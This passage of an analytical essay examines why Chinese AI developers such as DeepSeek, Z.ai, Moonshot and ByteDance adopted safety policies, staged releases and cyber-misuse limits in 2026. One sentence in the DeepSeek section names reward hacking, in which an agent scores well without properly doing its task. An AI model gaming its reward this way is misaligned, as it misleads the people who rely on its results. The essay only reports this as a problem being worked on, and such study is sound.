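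- April 2026: China's final ethics review rules came out.
- August 2026: EU enforcement began, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813.
- September and October 2026: TC260's third framework, the export control proposal and the SemiAnalysis count came out.
- 25 November 2026: Concordia AI published the assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned.
- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek published its policy.

Two American companies also made announcements just before DeepSeek did. On 18 November, OpenAI described how it manages risks from training to release, and disclosed that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. These announcements may have affected when DeepSeek published, but they can hardly explain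 what it wrote. A company is unlikely to draft a 12-page policy and set up a committee in three days, and the outside assessment was under way before OpenAI's post.

### Why DeepSeek might have published

DeepSeek had already tested for severe risks before 2026, so its main changes that year were to start disclosing its work and to write down rules for withholding weights.

DeepSeek attributes the policy to models becoming more powerful. This fits the timing, because it has promised a V4.1 Pro, which might be its first model to reach L2 under the new system. The company also had technical problems to solve, such as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task properly. AI Safety in China covered its work on this in October. But growing capabilities would explain private rules just as well as public ones. V4 Pro was also behind the best open models in Concordia's tests,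 so rivals with stronger models had at least as much reason to publish such a policy.

Regulation explains more of the policy, though not all of it. DeepSeek has disclosed information under regulatory pressure before. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company published a document on its training data, with warnings about errors and abuse, as Beijing was tightening its oversight. TC260's open discussion of loss of control in September 2026 would have made the subject less risky for a Chinese company to raise, and may have weakened the reason for silence that Sun gave a year earlier.

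DeepSeek may also have wanted to prevent stricter rules. The export controls were not yet final, and some Chinese scholars wanted stronger checks on open weights. A company with its own credible levels could argue that officials didn't need to impose theirs. But no Chinese rule required DeepSeek to publish a red-line policy. If officials had asked for one, it would be hard to explain why the policy disappeared the next day.

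Pressure from foreign customers and regulators could explain the European vocabulary. A European company that wants to build a DeepSeek model into a product now has reason to ask for safety documents, and the promised model cards would give it some. But the text that the press describes is in Chinese, which is odd if it was meant mainly for EU regulators or German manufacturers, unless an English version was to follow. DeepSeek also showed little wish to please European officials in its 2025 reply to the Italian data protection authority.

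The policy does little to address foreign governments' stated reasons for restricting DeepSeek. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* describes how Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked its app or banned it from government devices. Their concerns were mostly about data and national security. DeepSeek's red lines for biological weapons don't address these concerns, though its argument that users can run open models on their own machines partly does.

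Western critics are more likely to have influenced DeepSeek's promise to publish model cards. SemiAnalysis had complained that companies seldom published a safety result for the specific model they were releasing, and DeepSeek promised one less than two months later. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, had also scored the company zero for explaining how it acquires training data, which the cards must now cover in some form. But the EU and Chinese bodies were asking for disclosure too, and DeepSeek may have hired Concordia AI before SemiAnalysis published its count, in which case it had already decided to disclose more. Neither SemiAnalysis nor Stanford CRFM can point to a phrase, test or date in the policy that could only have come from it.

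Investors may also have influenced the policy. Yicai reported in November that 31 investors had emerged in what appeared to be a very large DeepSeek funding round. Sun's comparison suggests that a company seeking outside money might start to find risk disclosure useful, as American companies do. There is no direct evidence that any investor asked for the policy.

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are therefore the most likely to have shaped what DeepSeek wrote, and Chinese regulators are the most likely to have made it set up the committee. Any of these pressures could have led DeepSeek to publish, or someone inside the company who had wanted to do so since 2025 could have.

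It is also too early to say whether DeepSeek's practice has changed beyond disclosure. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, and 程 asks how DeepSeek will measure a safety margin. The first L2 model will be a good test, especially if a rival is about to release a similar model and the committee would prefer to wait.

### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages by 10 September, when AI Safety in China covered it. In a staged release, a company releases a model gradually, for instance to trusted testers first, then through its own service and only later as weights. This lets the company see how people misuse the model while it can still change its plans. Z.ai's safeguards on its own service looked for harmful cyber activity, which suggests that hacking was its main concern.

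It is unclear whether a bad result could have stopped Z.ai from releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. If so, the stages worked as a safety test, but if Z.ai would have kept to a preset date regardless, they mostly gave defenders some extra time.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, so a staged release alone is weak evidence of who influenced Z.ai. The Seoul commitments, which Z.ai signed, are a possible influence, but they don't require staged releases, and Z.ai had already ignored their clearest requirement, to publish a framework. TC260's latest framework and the October export proposal both came after the launch, so neither can have prompted the staging, although officials may have raised similar concerns privately before then.

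Z.ai may have influenced its rivals in turn. Tencent planned to publish Hy4's weights days after its November launch, and DeepSeek's staff must consider a staged release for L2 models under the company's policy. DeepSeek's managers probably find the example of a Beijing competitor that kept selling its models more persuasive than a foreign recommendation, though DeepSeek does not appear to credit Z.ai.

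### Moonshot's limits on cyberattacks

On 29 October, AI Safety in China reported Moonshot's curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. A company can limit such use in two ways. It can block requests and suspend accounts on its own service, but this doesn't affect downloaded copies of the model. It can also make the model itself worse at attacks, for example by leaving some material out of its training, and downloaded copies of that model will then be worse at them too. Weakening the model has a commercial cost, because the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a programmer fix it.

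Alibaba and Tencent later announced that they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models. They said they aimed to lower the risks of releasing open weights, according to 观察者网. The three companies compete with one another and acted within weeks, which suggests a common cause.

The proposed export controls are a strong candidate for explaining Moonshot's limits. The commerce ministry proposed them, including the ban on malicious-code technology, thirteen days before the newsletter covered the limits. The largest Moonshot and Alibaba models would need a licence, and showing that a model was poor at cyberattacks could make an application easier. But Moonshot may have been working on the limits for longer than thirteen days, and by then every developer could see that AI was getting much better at hacking. If the limits apply only to Moonshot's own service, they would also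 do little to address the ministry's concern about exported technology.

Some other routes are easier to rule out. Moonshot signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the AIIA pledge, so it was not keeping a promise made in either. It also didn't respond when independent researchers criticised the safety of Kimi K2.5, which makes it less likely that further foreign criticism persuaded it. A statement from Moonshot naming the export list, a customer or a particular test as its reason would be better evidence than the timing.

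### ByteDance's safety department

ByteDance had set up a new safety department by 15 October, according to AI Safety in China. Unlike an ethics committee, which meets to review other people's work, a department can employ specialists who build tests, run them on every new model and follow up on failures.

The AIIA pledge may have contributed to ByteDance's new department, since the pledge's first commitment is to set up a safety team with a designated leader. But ByteDance signed it in December 2024, almost two years before the department appeared, so the evidence that the pledge led to the department is weak. The ethics rules of April 2026 are closer in time, but they require a committee rather than a department. The scientist dialogues also had a contact at ByteDance, Li Hang, who was its head of research in early 2024, but nothing is known to connect him with the new department.

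The department's name alone would reveal little about its work, because a department for *anquan* could deal mainly with hackers or harmful content, and ByteDance's large social media platforms need people for both. Outsiders would learn more from whom it hires, whether it tests Seed models for biological and cyber risks before launch, and whether its head can delay a release without the product team's agreement.
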